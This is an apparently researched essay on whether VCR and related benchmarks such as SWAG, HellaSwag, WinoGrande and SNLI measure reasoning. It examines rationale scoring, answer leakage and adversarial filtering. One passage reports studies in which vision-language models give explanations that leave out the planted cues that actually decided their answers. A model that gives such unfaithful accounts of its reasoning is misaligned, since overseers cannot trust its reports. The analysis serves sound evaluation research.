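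Cues within the options also remain. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on MMMU-Pro from the options alone, with ten options per question. Models may not rely on such cues when they also have the question.

The recent benchmark most similar to VCR-CS is *TRIAD* (2026), which asks groups of related questions about ambiguous scenes with text, images and sound. The strongest model got 90.4% of the questions right but only 71.2% of the groups entirely right. The paper interprets such gaps as a sign that a model's understanding of a scene is unstable, but errors scattered at random would also produce a gap. At 90.4% per question, they would leave 74% of groups of three entirely right, and 67% of groups of four. Still, 71.2% is far above the 20% to 25% of pairs that the older models got entirely right on VCR-CS. Cues may explain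 part of the higher score, because Gemini 3.1 Pro still got 57.2% of the groups entirely right without the images.

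## Does choosing the right rationale show that the answer was reasoned?

VCR requires models to choose a rationale because they can pick the right answer for a bad reason. *From Recognition to Cognition* sets the goal of answering correctly "for the right reasons" and uses the combined score for answer and rationale, Q→AR, as its main measure.

In one of the paper's examples, the question is what will happen next, and R2C chose the correct answer, that [person2] will say how cute [person4]'s children are. It then gave 60% of its probability to a rationale in which [person4] is facing a crib, and 31% to the correct rationale, that [person4] is showing [person2] a photo and [person2] will want to be polite. Zellers and colleagues conclude that the model wrongly treated the scene as containing a crib. Q→A alone would have counted the item as a success.

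Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj (2025), in *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination*, make a stronger claim. Their survey of multimodal benchmarks compares the rationale to showing your work in an exam. It argues that since random guessing gets only 6.25% on Q→AR, compared with 25% on Q→A, shortcuts become "extremely unlikely". (The survey also gives people over 90% and R2C about 65% on Q→AR. Those are their scores on answers alone, and the combined figures are 85.0% and 44.0%.)

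### Luck and shortcuts

A lower chance rate reduces the effect of lucky guesses, but it doesn't prevent a model from using shortcuts. If one cue identifies the right answer in 60% of items and another independently identifies the right rationale in 60%, a model that uses both scores 36% on Q→AR without any reasoning, nearly six times the chance rate. BERT scored very close to this, 35.0%, without seeing the images.

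Luck was never much of a problem for VCR, because its test set is too large for a model to score well by guessing.

The combined score also does little to separate models given the picture from those given only the text. Text-only BERT achieves 72% of R2C's above-chance score on answers, 93% on rationales and 76% on the two combined. Q→A alone is a slightly better measure of how much the picture contributes.

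### Two models, two questions

The crib example is weaker evidence than it looks, because R2C is two separately trained copies of a model, one that chooses answers and one that chooses rationales. The answer copy was never given the rationales, so the rationale copy's mistake in choosing the crib is not evidence about why the answer copy was right.

Li and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that most later systems work the same way. They also tried training a single model on both subtasks, and it scored slightly higher, probably because it had twice as much training data. But a shared model still makes the two choices separately, so the rationale it picks need not reflect how it chose the answer.

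*Enforcing Reasoning in Visual Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) objects mainly to training the rationale model with the correct answer supplied, which it argues assumes that the answer model is always right. Its method instead appends the model's predicted answer to the question before choosing a rationale, so that information can flow between the two parts during training. The paper reports competitive scores and adds that models given the correct answer are bound to do better.

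For a given pair of trained models, supplying the correct answer raises the QA→R score but not the combined Q→AR score. An item counts towards Q→AR only if the model chose the correct answer, in which case the predicted answer and the supplied one are identical. The remaining objection is that the answer is already fixed when the model selects a rationale to go with it.

### Why systems may not use rationales to find answers

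The leaderboard page, *Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, gives the reason for its answer-first rule: the rationales "leak information about the correct answer".

In another item from the original paper, the rationales give away the answer. The question is why [person1] is pointing a gun at [person2]. The possible answers are that [person1] wants to kill [person2], that [person1] and [person3] are robbing the bank and [person2] is its manager, that [person2] has upset [person1], and that [person2] is [person1]'s daughter. All four rationales mention a bank or robbers, so a system that read them first could choose the bank answer without looking at the picture or the question. Even the wrong rationales point to the correct answer, because adversarial matching selected them for their relevance to the question and that answer together.

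An experiment by Li and colleagues (2022) suggests how large the leak is. They gave three models the picture, the question and the correct rationale, and had them choose the answer. The models scored about 93%, compared with 66% to 71% for the corresponding models without the rationale. A system that broke the rule would probably gain less, because it would see four rationales without knowing which was correct. Some of the gain is also legitimate, because a good reason for an answer often describes what is happening in the scene.

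The submission format meant to enforce the rule requires 4 predictions for the answers and 16 for the rationales, one for each pairing of an answer with a rationale. The format also allows for the test labels being secret. A team doesn't know which answer is correct, so it has to give its rationale model each of the four in turn.

The format is a weak safeguard because no one can tell from the 20 numbers how a system arrived at the first 4. A team could let its answer model read all the rationales and still fill in the form correctly, so the rule depends largely on trust.

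The rule is also awkward because the combined score is supposed to show that the answer rests on the rationale, but a valid entry can't use the rationales to choose its answer. People often consider the reasons for several answers before settling on one. VCR has to forbid a version of this because its rationale options reveal too much about the correct answer.

### The combined score is almost a product

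If the choices of answer and rationale came from one understanding of the scene, a model that understood the diner would tend to get both right, and one that misread it would tend to get both wrong. If success on one were unrelated to success on the other, Q→AR accuracy would equal Q→A accuracy multiplied by QA→R accuracy.

The published scores are enough to check this. The last two columns show how often the right rationale was chosen, first when the answer was right (Q→AR divided by Q→A) and then when it was wrong. GPT4RoI is a leaderboard entry from 2023.

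| | Q→A | QA→R | Product | Reported Q→AR | Right rationale after right answer | Right rationale after wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, no picture | 53.9 | 64.5 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 64.9 | 64.0 |
| R2C | 65.1 | 67.3 | 43.8 | 44.0 | 67.6 | 66.8 |
| GPT4RoI | 89.4 | 91.0 | 81.4 | 81.6 | 91.3 | 88.7 |
| People | 91.0 | 93.0 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 93.4 | 88.9 |

R2C's combined score could have been as high as 65.1% if it had chosen the right rationale every time it chose the right answer. It scored 44.0%, only 0.2 points above the product of its answer and rationale accuracies. The product is within about a point of the reported score for 121 of the 122 leaderboard entries. The exception is MUR, a weak entry from 2021, which scored 25.6% where the product is 21.4%.

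So Q→AR adds almost no information to the two subtask scores, though it can be a convenient summary. For example, an entry called SG-QA-model scored 70.9% on answers but 24.9% on rationales. Its combined score of 17.7% puts it near the bottom of the table, but the low rationale score already shows the problem.

It is tempting to conclude that models don't connect their answers to reasons. The human scores rule out that inference, since they are nearly independent too. The study design probably explains much of this. Five workers chose the answers to 200 questions, and a different five chose the rationales with the correct answers in front of them, so nobody justified an answer of their own. (The human gap in the last two columns also means very little, because people got only about 18 answers wrong.)

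Supplying the correct answer further weakens the connection between the two choices, because it can correct the misreading that led to a wrong answer. The main remaining connection is general difficulty, since a dark or confusing still should make both choices harder, but even that seems to matter little. This procedure would produce near-independence whether or not the answers came from reasoning, so near-independence isn't evidence either way.

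Li and colleagues (2023) examined individual items for three later models and found the same thing. About three quarters of the right answers were paired with the right rationale, as were about three quarters of the wrong answers. They infer from the first figure that the models reached some of the right answers differently from how people do, but this doesn't follow, because a separate model chose the rationales. They suspect that the second figure comes from shortcuts between the correct answer and its rationale. They may be right, but a rationale model that reasoned perfectly would also choose the right rationale after a wrong answer, because it is never shown the wrong answer.

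### How much the supplied answer gives away

The evidence is better for shortcuts between answers and rationales. Li and colleagues (2022) removed the question from QA→R, leaving only the picture, the correct answer and the four rationales. R2C's score fell from 67.2% to 66.3%, HGL's from 70.6% to 69.8%, and CCN's from 70.5% to 70.4%.

Removing the visual features lowered R2C's accuracy on the same subtask by 4.0 points, while removing the question and answer together lowered it by 23.7. R2C therefore relies mostly on the text of the supplied answer to choose a rationale. In one of the paper's examples, R2C chose the right answer but then a wrong rationale, which shared more words with the question and answer than the right rationale did, including a person tag and the word "attractive".

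It can be possible to justify a VCR answer without knowing the question, because the answer is usually a full statement about the scene. In the diner item, the rationale about a server who may not know who ordered what fits the pancakes answer even without the question about pointing. Li and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that visual reasoning becomes meaningless without the question because VCR is a question-driven task. People might also do well without the question, but nobody seems to have tested them.

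The result shows that QA→R tests whether a model can recognise support for a given claim, which is a narrower skill than the name suggests. A model can do this well without being able to explain why the claim answers the question.

Li and colleagues also measured attention, the weights with which a model draws on each word of its input. When the models chose a rationale, the median share of attention on the answer rather than the question was 0.72 for HGL, 0.78 for R2C and 0.86 for CCN. Answers are slightly longer than questions in VCR, so equal attention to every word would give about 0.53.

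R2C's attention to the answer doesn't prove that the model ignored the question. Its text representations come from BERT, which reads the question and answer together, so the representation of an answer word can already contain information from the question. The small drop in accuracy when the question is removed is stronger evidence because it measures how much the question affects the model's choices.

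### Training the two steps together

The same paper proposes a remedy called ARC (Answering and Reasoning Coupling). ARC adds a third task, QR→A, in which a model chooses the answer given the question and the correct rationale. This is the task on which models scored about 93%. ARC first trains a model on QR→A, then uses it to teach the models for the other two tasks.

For answers, the ordinary Q→A model learns to match the teacher's probabilities as well as the correct labels:

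$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Q→A}} = \alpha\, D_{KL}(p^{C}\,\|\,p^{A}) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}^{A}$$

Here $p^C$ and $p^A$ are the softened probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the four answers, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart they are. $\mathcal{L}^A$ is the usual loss on the correct labels, and α balances the two terms. For rationales, a second term pulls the student's internal features for the correct rationale towards the teacher's features for the correct answer. The teacher is not used at test time, so the system still answers without seeing any rationales.

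These are the validation scores before and after adding ARC. The last column multiplies the two new subtask scores.

| Model | Q→A | QA→R | Q→AR | Product with ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 63.8 → 66.2 | 67.2 → 69.1 | 43.1 → 45.9 | 45.7 |
| CCN | 66.6 → 69.0 | 68.3 → 71.1 | 45.5 → 49.3 | 49.1 |
| TAB-VCR | 69.9 → 70.5 | 72.2 → 73.1 | 50.6 → 51.8 | 51.5 |
| VL-BERT | 72.6 → 72.8 | 74.0 → 74.7 | 54.0 → 54.5 | 54.4 |
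| UNITER | 74.4 → 74.5 | 76.9 → 77.1 | 57.5 → 57.7 | 57.4 |

After ARC, each combined score is still within 0.3 points of the product of the answer and rationale scores (last column), so right answers and right rationales coincide hardly more often than they would if they were independent. ARC made the models better at each task without visibly linking the two tasks. Li and colleagues take the gains as evidence that answering and explaining need to be coupled, but a simpler explanation is that the students learned from a teacher with extra information.

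The gains are also small for the stronger models, and CCN's gain may be smaller than it looks. In the paper's test of removing the question, plain CCN scored 70.5% on rationales. Measured against that score, the gain would be 0.6 points instead of 2.8. ARC helped with paraphrased items, raising R2C's answer score from 52.8% to 56.4%, so it may make models a little less dependent on exact wording.

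The paper also includes an item where ARC was marked wrong for choosing a rationale that the researchers concede does explain the right answer. Under Q→AR, a model gets no credit for a good reason that differs from the one the worker wrote.

### Questions about the same scene

Another way to check whether a model understood a scene is to ask it more questions about the scene. In *Understanding ME?*, Wang, You and colleagues (2022) built about 630,000 multiple-choice sub-questions for VCR's images. Visual sub-questions come from captions of the film clips, textual ones from VCR's own questions and answers, and background ones from ConceptNet, a database of commonsense relations. Software breaks each statement into a subject, a relation and an object, such as "boy", "in front of" and "people", and turns these into a question like "What is the boy in front of?" It makes wrong options by replacing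 one of the parts.

The team tested three models trained on VCR but not on the sub-questions:

| Model | VCR answers | Visual | Textual | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-BERT | 75.5 | 55.0 | 56.2 | 55.8 |
| UNITER | 76.6 | 57.8 | 57.5 | 56.3 |
| VILLA | 78.3 | 58.4 | 61.1 | 56.6 |

Individual crowd workers got 89% of a sample of human-checked sub-questions right, and the most common choice among five workers was right 99% of the time.

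The paper concludes that models which answer a VCR question correctly often fail on related sub-questions, but its direct evidence for this is unreliable. It reports how often a model got both the VCR question and a sub-question right. For the models in the table above, these figures equal the product of the two separate accuracies to within about a hundredth of a percentage point. (For VL-BERT, this holds with the 75.67% accuracy the paper gives for it elsewhere.) Real counts would almost never match so closely, so the researchers probably calculated the figures from the two accuracies.

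The averages still support a weaker version of the claim. VL-BERT scored 20.5 points lower on visual sub-questions than on VCR. If each VCR item had one sub-question, VL-BERT must have answered the VCR question correctly but missed the sub-question in at least 20.5% of items, and possibly many more. Even 20.5% of items would be more than a quarter of its correct VCR answers.

Some of these failures probably occur because the sub-questions are worded differently from VCR's questions. When VL-BERT was also trained on sub-questions, its scores rose by 5 to 7 points, to 60.1% on the visual ones and 62.8% on the textual ones, still far below the crowd workers. Its VCR score rose by only about a point. A model can evidently do well on VCR without a general understanding of the scene that would let it answer simpler questions, and the rationale score doesn't show this.

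### Choosing a reason and writing one

A more basic limitation of VCR's rationales is that the options never describe a shortcut. Suppose a model chose the pancakes answer because it was the only one that mentioned food. All four rationales are statements about people in a scene, and the model has to pick one, so its choice can't show that it matched a word to the picture.

A model that writes its own explanation could mention the cue it used, but it may not. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) distinguishes plausible explanations, which satisfy a human reader, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model reached its answer. QA→R tests at most whether a model can recognise a plausible explanation.

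The paper tests faithfulness by removing one object from a picture with an image editor. If removing a backpack changes the model's answer probabilities a lot, a faithful explanation should mention the backpack. With $p_k$ and $p'_k$ as the probabilities of option $k$ before and after the edit, the size of the change is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - p'_k|.$$

If the probability of the correct option falls from 0.7 to 0.4 and that of another rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the change is 0.3. The score is the correlation between this change and whether the explanation mentions the object, calculated across thousands of picture pairs. The score would be zero if the mentions were unrelated to the object's influence.

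On questions from A-OKVQA, eight open models averaged a weak correlation of 0.200 when they wrote out their reasoning before answering, and 0.303 when they answered first and explained afterwards. The correlations were also weak on SNLI-VE, which tests whether a picture supports a statement, averaging 0.129 and 0.264. The explanations sometimes left out an object that mattered a great deal and mentioned one that hardly mattered.

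Explaining after answering did better than reasoning first for every model on both datasets, which is somewhat reassuring about VCR, where the answer also comes first. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference. In a control test, the editor reproduced 500 pictures without removing anything, and the average change for the one model tested was 0.079 when it reasoned first and 0.035 when it answered first. This extra noise would lower the correlation for reasoning first even if both kinds of explanation were equally faithful.

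In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) used 50 pictures of coloured polygons for which Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, had named the right colour. They then added a deliberate shortcut to each picture, in the form of marks indicating that a wrong option was correct. The model chose that option 44 times, and in 40 of those cases its explanation didn't mention the marks. When the team also added a written hint for the same wrong option, the model followed the cues 49 times, and its explanation mentioned neither cue in only 6 of those cases.

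The explanations had become more explicit about the cues while the answers got worse. Even so, 35 of the 49 were incomplete because they mentioned only the written hint. Results also varied between models. A subtle regularity in a dataset, such as correct answers tending to repeat words from the question, may be much harder for a model to report than an obvious planted hint.

Training can encourage models to produce visual explanations that have little effect on their answers. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied models whose reasoning mixes text with pieces of the image. They altered each part and found that changes to the visual part had little effect on the final prediction. They attribute this to a training reward that models receive for including visual material in the right format, whether or not it is correct. VCR has a similar weakness,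 because it gives a model credit for selecting a good rationale whether or not that rationale influenced the answer.

Researchers can check the reasoning a model writes out. In *Journey Before Destination*, Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025) split it into steps that describe the picture and steps that draw inferences, then had other models check each description against the image. They point out that a model can reach a right answer through false descriptions, or describe the picture accurately and still answer wrongly. Their method detects and rewrites false descriptions, which made them less common while preserving answer accuracy. If accuracy doesn't depend on whether the descriptions are true, the model may not have relied on them much. Even a true description doesn't prove that the model relied on it, so this check works best together with tests that change the picture.

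VCR's rationales would help with such a test because many name the evidence for the answer. In the diner item, researchers could edit the image to remove the food that [person3] is bringing to the table. A model that relied on the food should become less confident in the pancakes answer, while the confidence of a model that matched words in the question to words in the options should hardly change.

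## Does building or filtering a test against a model make it measure reasoning better?

Every wrong option in VCR is something a person wrote, because adversarial matching only rearranges real answers. Earlier in 2018, Zellers, Bisk and Choi had tried a different method, adversarial filtering. One model generates more wrong options than the test needs, and another selects which to keep. Variants of this method produced several of the best-known commonsense benchmarks. It reliably makes a test harder for the models of its day, but that doesn't necessarily make the test a better measure of reasoning.

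### Replacing the distractors that a model rejects

*SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method together with a benchmark of 113,000 questions about what happens next in a video. Each question consists of a caption, the start of the next caption and four possible endings. In one question, a woman on a stage takes a seat at a piano. The correct ending, from the real next caption, is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. One wrong ending is that she sits on a bench as her sister plays with the doll.

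A language model wrote 1,023 candidate endings for every question. The team kept nine of them at a time and improved the selection in a loop:

1. Split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
2. Use the training part to train a discriminator, a model that tells real endings from machine-written ones.
3. In the test part, find the distractors that the discriminator rates below the real ending, and replace up to two per question with unused candidates that it rates higher.
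4. Repeat with a new split until the discriminator's accuracy stops falling.

Because the discriminator always judges questions it hasn't trained on, the loop targets patterns that carry over from one question to another.

SWAG's discriminator combined four small models that used features such as length, word choice and the sequence of common words. The team chose weak models so that the filter would remove stylistic cues but not anything that requires understanding events. Filtering reduced the discriminator's accuracy from about 60% to near chance. Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five of the surviving distractors, and the team dropped those that the workers marked as gibberish or preferred to the real ending.

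Adversarial matching has no such loop, and never trains a model on the finished items to see which distractors are too easy.

The best model in the SWAG paper scored 59.2%, compared with 88% for people. Zellers and colleagues warned that subtle artefacts probably remained, since they filtered only on style.

### Why BERT did so well on SWAG

BERT came out soon afterwards and scored 86.7% on SWAG. In *HellaSwag*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) retrained it on altered versions of SWAG to find out why. With the endings alone, BERT still scored 74.8%, keeping 81% of its above-chance accuracy. When the team also shuffled the words of each ending, BERT scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored with the context and unshuffled endings. Shuffled words barely describe an event, so BERT must have learned to recognise the vocabulary of machine-written endings.

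The team then ran the filter again with BERT-Large, the bigger version of BERT, as the discriminator. When the candidates came from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%. When they came from GPT, a newer and better language model, it fell below 30%. A filter can only choose among the candidates it is given, so if all of them contain recognizable patterns from the model that wrote them, swapping them doesn't help.

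This is the best argument for VCR's approach. Its distractors have no traces of machine generation, and in *From Recognition to Cognition* BERT scored barely above chance when given only the answer options. But a test that passes this check with one model can fail it with a later one. Wang and colleagues later got much higher answer-only scores with RoBERTa, which suggests that VCR may have had a milder version of the same problem.

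### HellaSwag

HellaSwag rebuilt SWAG with stronger models, using GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT-Large to filter them. It has 70,000 questions, some from video captions and the rest from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. BERT-Large scored 47.3% on it and people scored 95.6%. ESIM+ELMo, the best of the original models on SWAG, scored 59% there and 33.3% on HellaSwag. A BERT-Large trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag, so most of what it had learned from SWAG was specific to that dataset.

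Some of the gap between people and models comes from how the team selected the items. On the video captions, filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to 25.5%, but people scored only 60% because many of GPT's short endings were sensible. Workers replaced such endings over several rounds, and the team kept the questions on which people agreed most. Human accuracy on this part rose to 94%, and BERT's rose to about 52%. The finished test therefore contains items selected for being hard for BERT and easy for people. The gap shows that such items exist, but not how common they are among ordinary questions about everyday events.

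Zellers and colleagues found that filtering works only within a "Goldilocks zone" of text length. People can't spot the mistakes in endings that are too short, while BERT can spot them in endings that are too long. Filtering lowered BERT's accuracy to about 35% on one-sentence WikiHow endings, 40% on two-sentence endings and 50% on three-sentence endings. The team chose two-sentence endings.

The zone also depends on the language model that writes the endings. If it writes badly, other models recognise its text, but if it writes as well as a person, its endings are no longer wrong. The authors accept this and propose that benchmarks evolve with the models, so that when models beat one version, researchers build another with the newest generator and discriminator. They consider the task solved only when nobody can build a new version that defeats the models. This is a sensible guard against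 calling the task solved too early, but attempts to build a new version could also fail because the generator had become too good to produce any wrong endings.

### Removing whole items

AFLite (lightweight adversarial filtering) deletes entire questions rather than changing their distractors. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) used it to build a large version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of expert-written puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In the standard example, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because it is too large, and the reader must decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. Crowd workers wrote WinoGrande's puzzles in pairs like this, which the paper calls twins.

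After other workers had checked the puzzles, 53,000 remained. The team used 6,000 of them to fine-tune RoBERTa and then discarded those. RoBERTa turned each of the other 47,000 into a vector of numbers. The rest of the procedure is cheap because the vectors never change. In each round, the program trains 64 simple linear classifiers, each on a random 10,000 items, and tests each one on the items it hasn't seen. The score of item $i$ is

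$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{\text{correct predictions for } i}{\text{all predictions for } i}.$$

The program deletes up to 500 of the highest-scoring items that score at least 0.75, then repeats the process with the rest. It stops when fewer than 500 items qualify. About a quarter of the puzzles remained (12,282).

On the finished test set, where chance is 50%, RoBERTa scored 79.1% and people scored 94.0%. RoBERTa trained on only the words around the blank scored 50.0%, so simple word association doesn't solve the items left after filtering.

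AFLite may also have removed some good items. One deleted pair is about a monkey that loved playing with some balls and ignored some blocks. The reader must decide which he found exciting or, in the twin sentence, dull. The paper classes this as a structural bias because the positive word goes with the thing the monkey loved and the negative word with the thing he ignored. But a person would solve the puzzle in nearly the same way, by knowing that animals play with what excites them. A linear classifier may solve such an item because the commonsense it requires is simple.

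The training results point the same way. RoBERTa scored 74.7% after training on 10,234 puzzles from the full collection, most of which AFLite had rejected from the benchmark. After training on the 9,248 filtered puzzles, it did no better than chance. If the rejected items had taught only cues that the test set lacks, they shouldn't have helped this much. (Training on small sets of hard items also sometimes fails for technical reasons, so the chance-level result may exaggerate the difference.)

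Filtering also left about a third of the surviving puzzles without their twin. Twins are a strong safeguard against shortcuts because a model that ignores the word that differs between them gets exactly one of the two right.

### Evidence that filtering removes real shortcuts

The strongest evidence for AFLite comes from models trained on filtered data and tested on other datasets. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) applied it to SNLI, the inference dataset in which the hypothesis alone often reveals the label. They then tested RoBERTa on HANS, a separate set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that rely on shared words and phrases. The last three columns give accuracy on each of HANS's three categories.

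| Training data | Items | Same words | Shared phrase | Shared clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of SNLI | 550,000 | 88.4 | 28.2 | 21.7 |
| Random subset | 182,000 | 56.6 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| Filtered by AFLite | 182,000 | 94.1 | 46.3 | 38.5 |

RoBERTa did better on every kind of trap when trained on the third of the data that AFLite kept than when trained on the whole dataset. The random subset shows that the improvement didn't come from having less data. The improvement is hard to explain unless AFLite removed items that trained RoBERTa to rely on misleading patterns.

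The higher HANS scores may not reflect better reasoning, because the team used only the pairs in which the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. A model that had become more reluctant to accept that anything follows would also score higher. On other tests, models trained on the filtered data did about as well as those trained on the full dataset. The benefit was smaller for images. EfficientNet-B7, an image classifier, scored 10.4% on a set of unusually difficult photographs after training on a filtered 40% of ImageNet, and 8.5% after training on a random 40%. It scored 20.6% after training on all of ImageNet.

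As a way of making a better test, AFLite has a more mixed record. Le Bras and colleagues filtered SNLI more strictly, using three different models to supply the vectors:

| Version of SNLI | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, hypothesis only | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 92.6 | 72.0 | 88.1 |
| Random subset | 88.3 | 70.4 | 88.1 |
| Filtered with ESIM | 78.9 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Filtered with BERT | 71.4 | 49.5 | 80.3 |
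| Filtered with RoBERTa | 62.6 | 48.5 | 77.8 |

After AFLite filtering, RoBERTa went from 4.5 points above people to 15 points below them. The hypothesis-only score fell by more than 20 points, so the filter removed a large part of the known shortcut. But the human error rate also nearly doubled, from 11.9% to 22.2%, and the paper acknowledges that AFLite may delete items that are simply easy.

The premise also contributes less after filtering. Adding the premise raised RoBERTa's score by 17.9 points on the random subset, but by only 14.1 on the set AFLite filtered using RoBERTa. If the filter had removed only items that can be answered from the hypothesis alone, the premise's contribution should have risen. AFLite's classifiers use the premise and hypothesis together, so they can't distinguish those items from ones that are easy once you read both sentences.

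### The choice of filtering model

If filtering revealed how hard items really are, the choice of filtering model shouldn't matter much. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, using 18 models and four datasets (SNLI, MultiNLI and two sets of multiple-choice commonsense questions). They filtered each validation set with each model in turn, then scored all 18 models on the remaining items.

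Stronger filters generally made the tests harder for every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI set, but none scored above 45% on the examples left by the strongest filter. But the ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter. Most models also fell several places in the ranking when the test had been filtered with that same model, and none rose. Adversarial NLI, a dataset in which people write examples to fool a particular model, showed signs of the same penalty. RoBERTa-Large, the target of the later rounds, scored well below chance on those rounds.

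HellaSwag is a partial exception, because BERT-Large was used to filter it and still got the highest score of any model in the paper. The filtering may still have reduced BERT-Large's lead, since nobody knows how far ahead it would have been on a test filtered with a different model. On another version of the WikiHow questions, filtered with the smaller BERT-Base, BERT-Large scored 63%.

Phang and colleagues also looked at the five human labels that come with each SNLI and MultiNLI item. The stronger the filter, the less the annotators agreed on the items it kept. Some of these items may be difficult but fair, while others are ambiguous or have the wrong label.

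Filtering a test against a model can sharply raise the share of items with wrong labels. Suppose 300 of 10,000 items are mislabelled, and a filter removes every item whose label a strong model predicts. If the model predicts 90% of the correct labels and none of the wrong ones, because it gives the sensible answer to the mislabelled items, then 970 correctly labelled items and all 300 mislabelled ones remain. The share of mislabelled items rises from 3% to 24%, and a model that reasoned perfectly would score 76% on the new test.

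The paper's conclusions are milder than these results might suggest. When a test is so hard that all models score close to chance, a few lucky answers can reorder them, so some instability in the rankings is expected. On the two commonsense sets, where scores stayed further above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher. Items on which people disagree can also be useful if the test asks models to predict the spread of human answers. Filtering with a varied group of models might reduce the unfairness to any one of them, but not the preference for disputed items, since every filter favored them. The paper advises against judging a test's difficulty by the performance of the model that filtered it.

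### HellaSwag in 2025

HellaSwag became a standard test for language models. The HellaSwag paper correctly predicted that the test wouldn't stay hard. It extrapolated that reaching human-level accuracy would take more than 100,000 years of computing on one graphics card, unless algorithms or hardware improved. Qwen 2.5, an open model with 32 billion parameters, has since reached about 92%.

That figure follows from the results in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues, 2025), first released as *What the HellaSwag?*. The researchers gave ten models the 10,042 validation questions, first in full and then with only the endings. The accuracies below are sums of the outcome shares they report. Under "likelihood", the model's answer is the ending to which it assigns the highest average probability. Under "choice", the model is given all four endings and names one.

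| Model | Method | With context | Endings only | Kept above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | Likelihood | 62% | 47% | 59% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | Likelihood | 84% | 62% | 63% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | Likelihood | 87% | 65% | 65% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32B | Choice | 92% | 70% | 67% |
| OLMo 2, 32B | Choice | 86% | 50% | 41% |

All ten models chose the right ending without seeing the context on 18% of the questions. BERT-Large, trained on HellaSwag's questions, had scored 47.3% with the context, about the same as the small Llama 3.2 model did with only the endings. Some of the ten may have seen HellaSwag's questions during pretraining, which the study can't rule out for models whose training data isn't public.

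The study's main result is that about 68% of the models' choices stayed the same when the context was removed or replaced with "Lorem ipsum" filler. Chizhov and colleagues conclude that the question text plays no decisive role in those cases. This overstates the problem for the strongest models. Qwen scored 92% with the context and 70% without it. Even if its success in one condition were unrelated to its success in the other, its answers would match on about 65% of questions, because most would be right both times. They matched on 70%. The endings-only accuracy is better evidence because it directly measures how many questions have an answer recognisable from the endings alone.

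Gemini 2.5 Flash also annotated every question. It flagged language errors in 68.6% of the sets of wrong endings but in only 24.1% of the right endings. It also flagged an utterly implausible construction among the wrong endings of 85.1% of questions, including one that recommends "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats" for a car. It marked 8% of questions as having more than one correct ending. Human annotators agreed with Gemini about as often as they agreed with each other. But the prompt specified which ending was meant to be right, so Gemini may have been more likely to flag problems in the others.

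HellaSwag's high rate of implausible wrong endings is partly intended, because those endings were supposed to be ridiculous to people. Recognizing that an ending is implausible can also take commonsense. One distractor advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds, and a model that rejects this without reading the context has used knowledge of the world. Rejecting the vinyl seats example doesn't show such knowledge. Chizhov and colleagues want distractors that are wrong only in relation to the context, which is the right standard for a test of inference. They also concede that HellaSwag gives a useful signal of general ability, though not one that isolates commonsense.

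On WinoGrande, removing the sentence lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, the only model tested, from 58.9% to 49.8%, which is chance. AFLite probably contributed little to this drop, because WinoGrande's options are usually single words or names and contain almost nothing for a model to recognise.

### Training a text-only model on the test set

*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a narrower filter. Its discriminator is given only the text of a visual benchmark, so any correct answers it gives don't depend on the picture.

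Their method, the Test-set Stress-Test, divides the benchmark's questions into five parts. Qwen2-7B, a language model that can't process images, trains on the questions, options and correct answers of four parts and then answers the fifth. After five rounds, it has answered every question without having trained on it. Each question gets a bias score, which for multiple choice is the probability that the model gives to the correct option. The team compares the average with the same model's score before this training.

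A blind model may succeed for two reasons. It may know from pretraining roughly how tall a refrigerator is, which it can use before seeing any of the benchmark. It may also learn patterns that exist only in the benchmark. In VSI-Bench, which asks about distances, sizes and positions in videos of rooms, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In one part of CV-Bench, a test about objects in pictures, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them.

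| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B before training | After training on the other parts | Gain | GPT-4o without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 | – |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 | – |
| VideoMME | 29.2 | 33.4 | +4.1 | 46.6 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 | 52.3 |

The large gains are on the two benchmarks that fill templates with objects and measurements. On MMMU, which has varied exam-style questions, training barely improved Qwen's score, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. Brown and colleagues conclude that success on MMMU without the images comes mostly from pretrained knowledge.

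That is probably right, with two qualifications. Qwen was trained on only about 700 MMMU questions per round, compared with about 4,100 for VSI-Bench, so it had less chance to learn a pattern. "Pretrained knowledge" could also include MMMU's own questions, if they were in GPT-4o's training data, and the experiment can't separate knowledge of a subject such as art history from memorization of the test.

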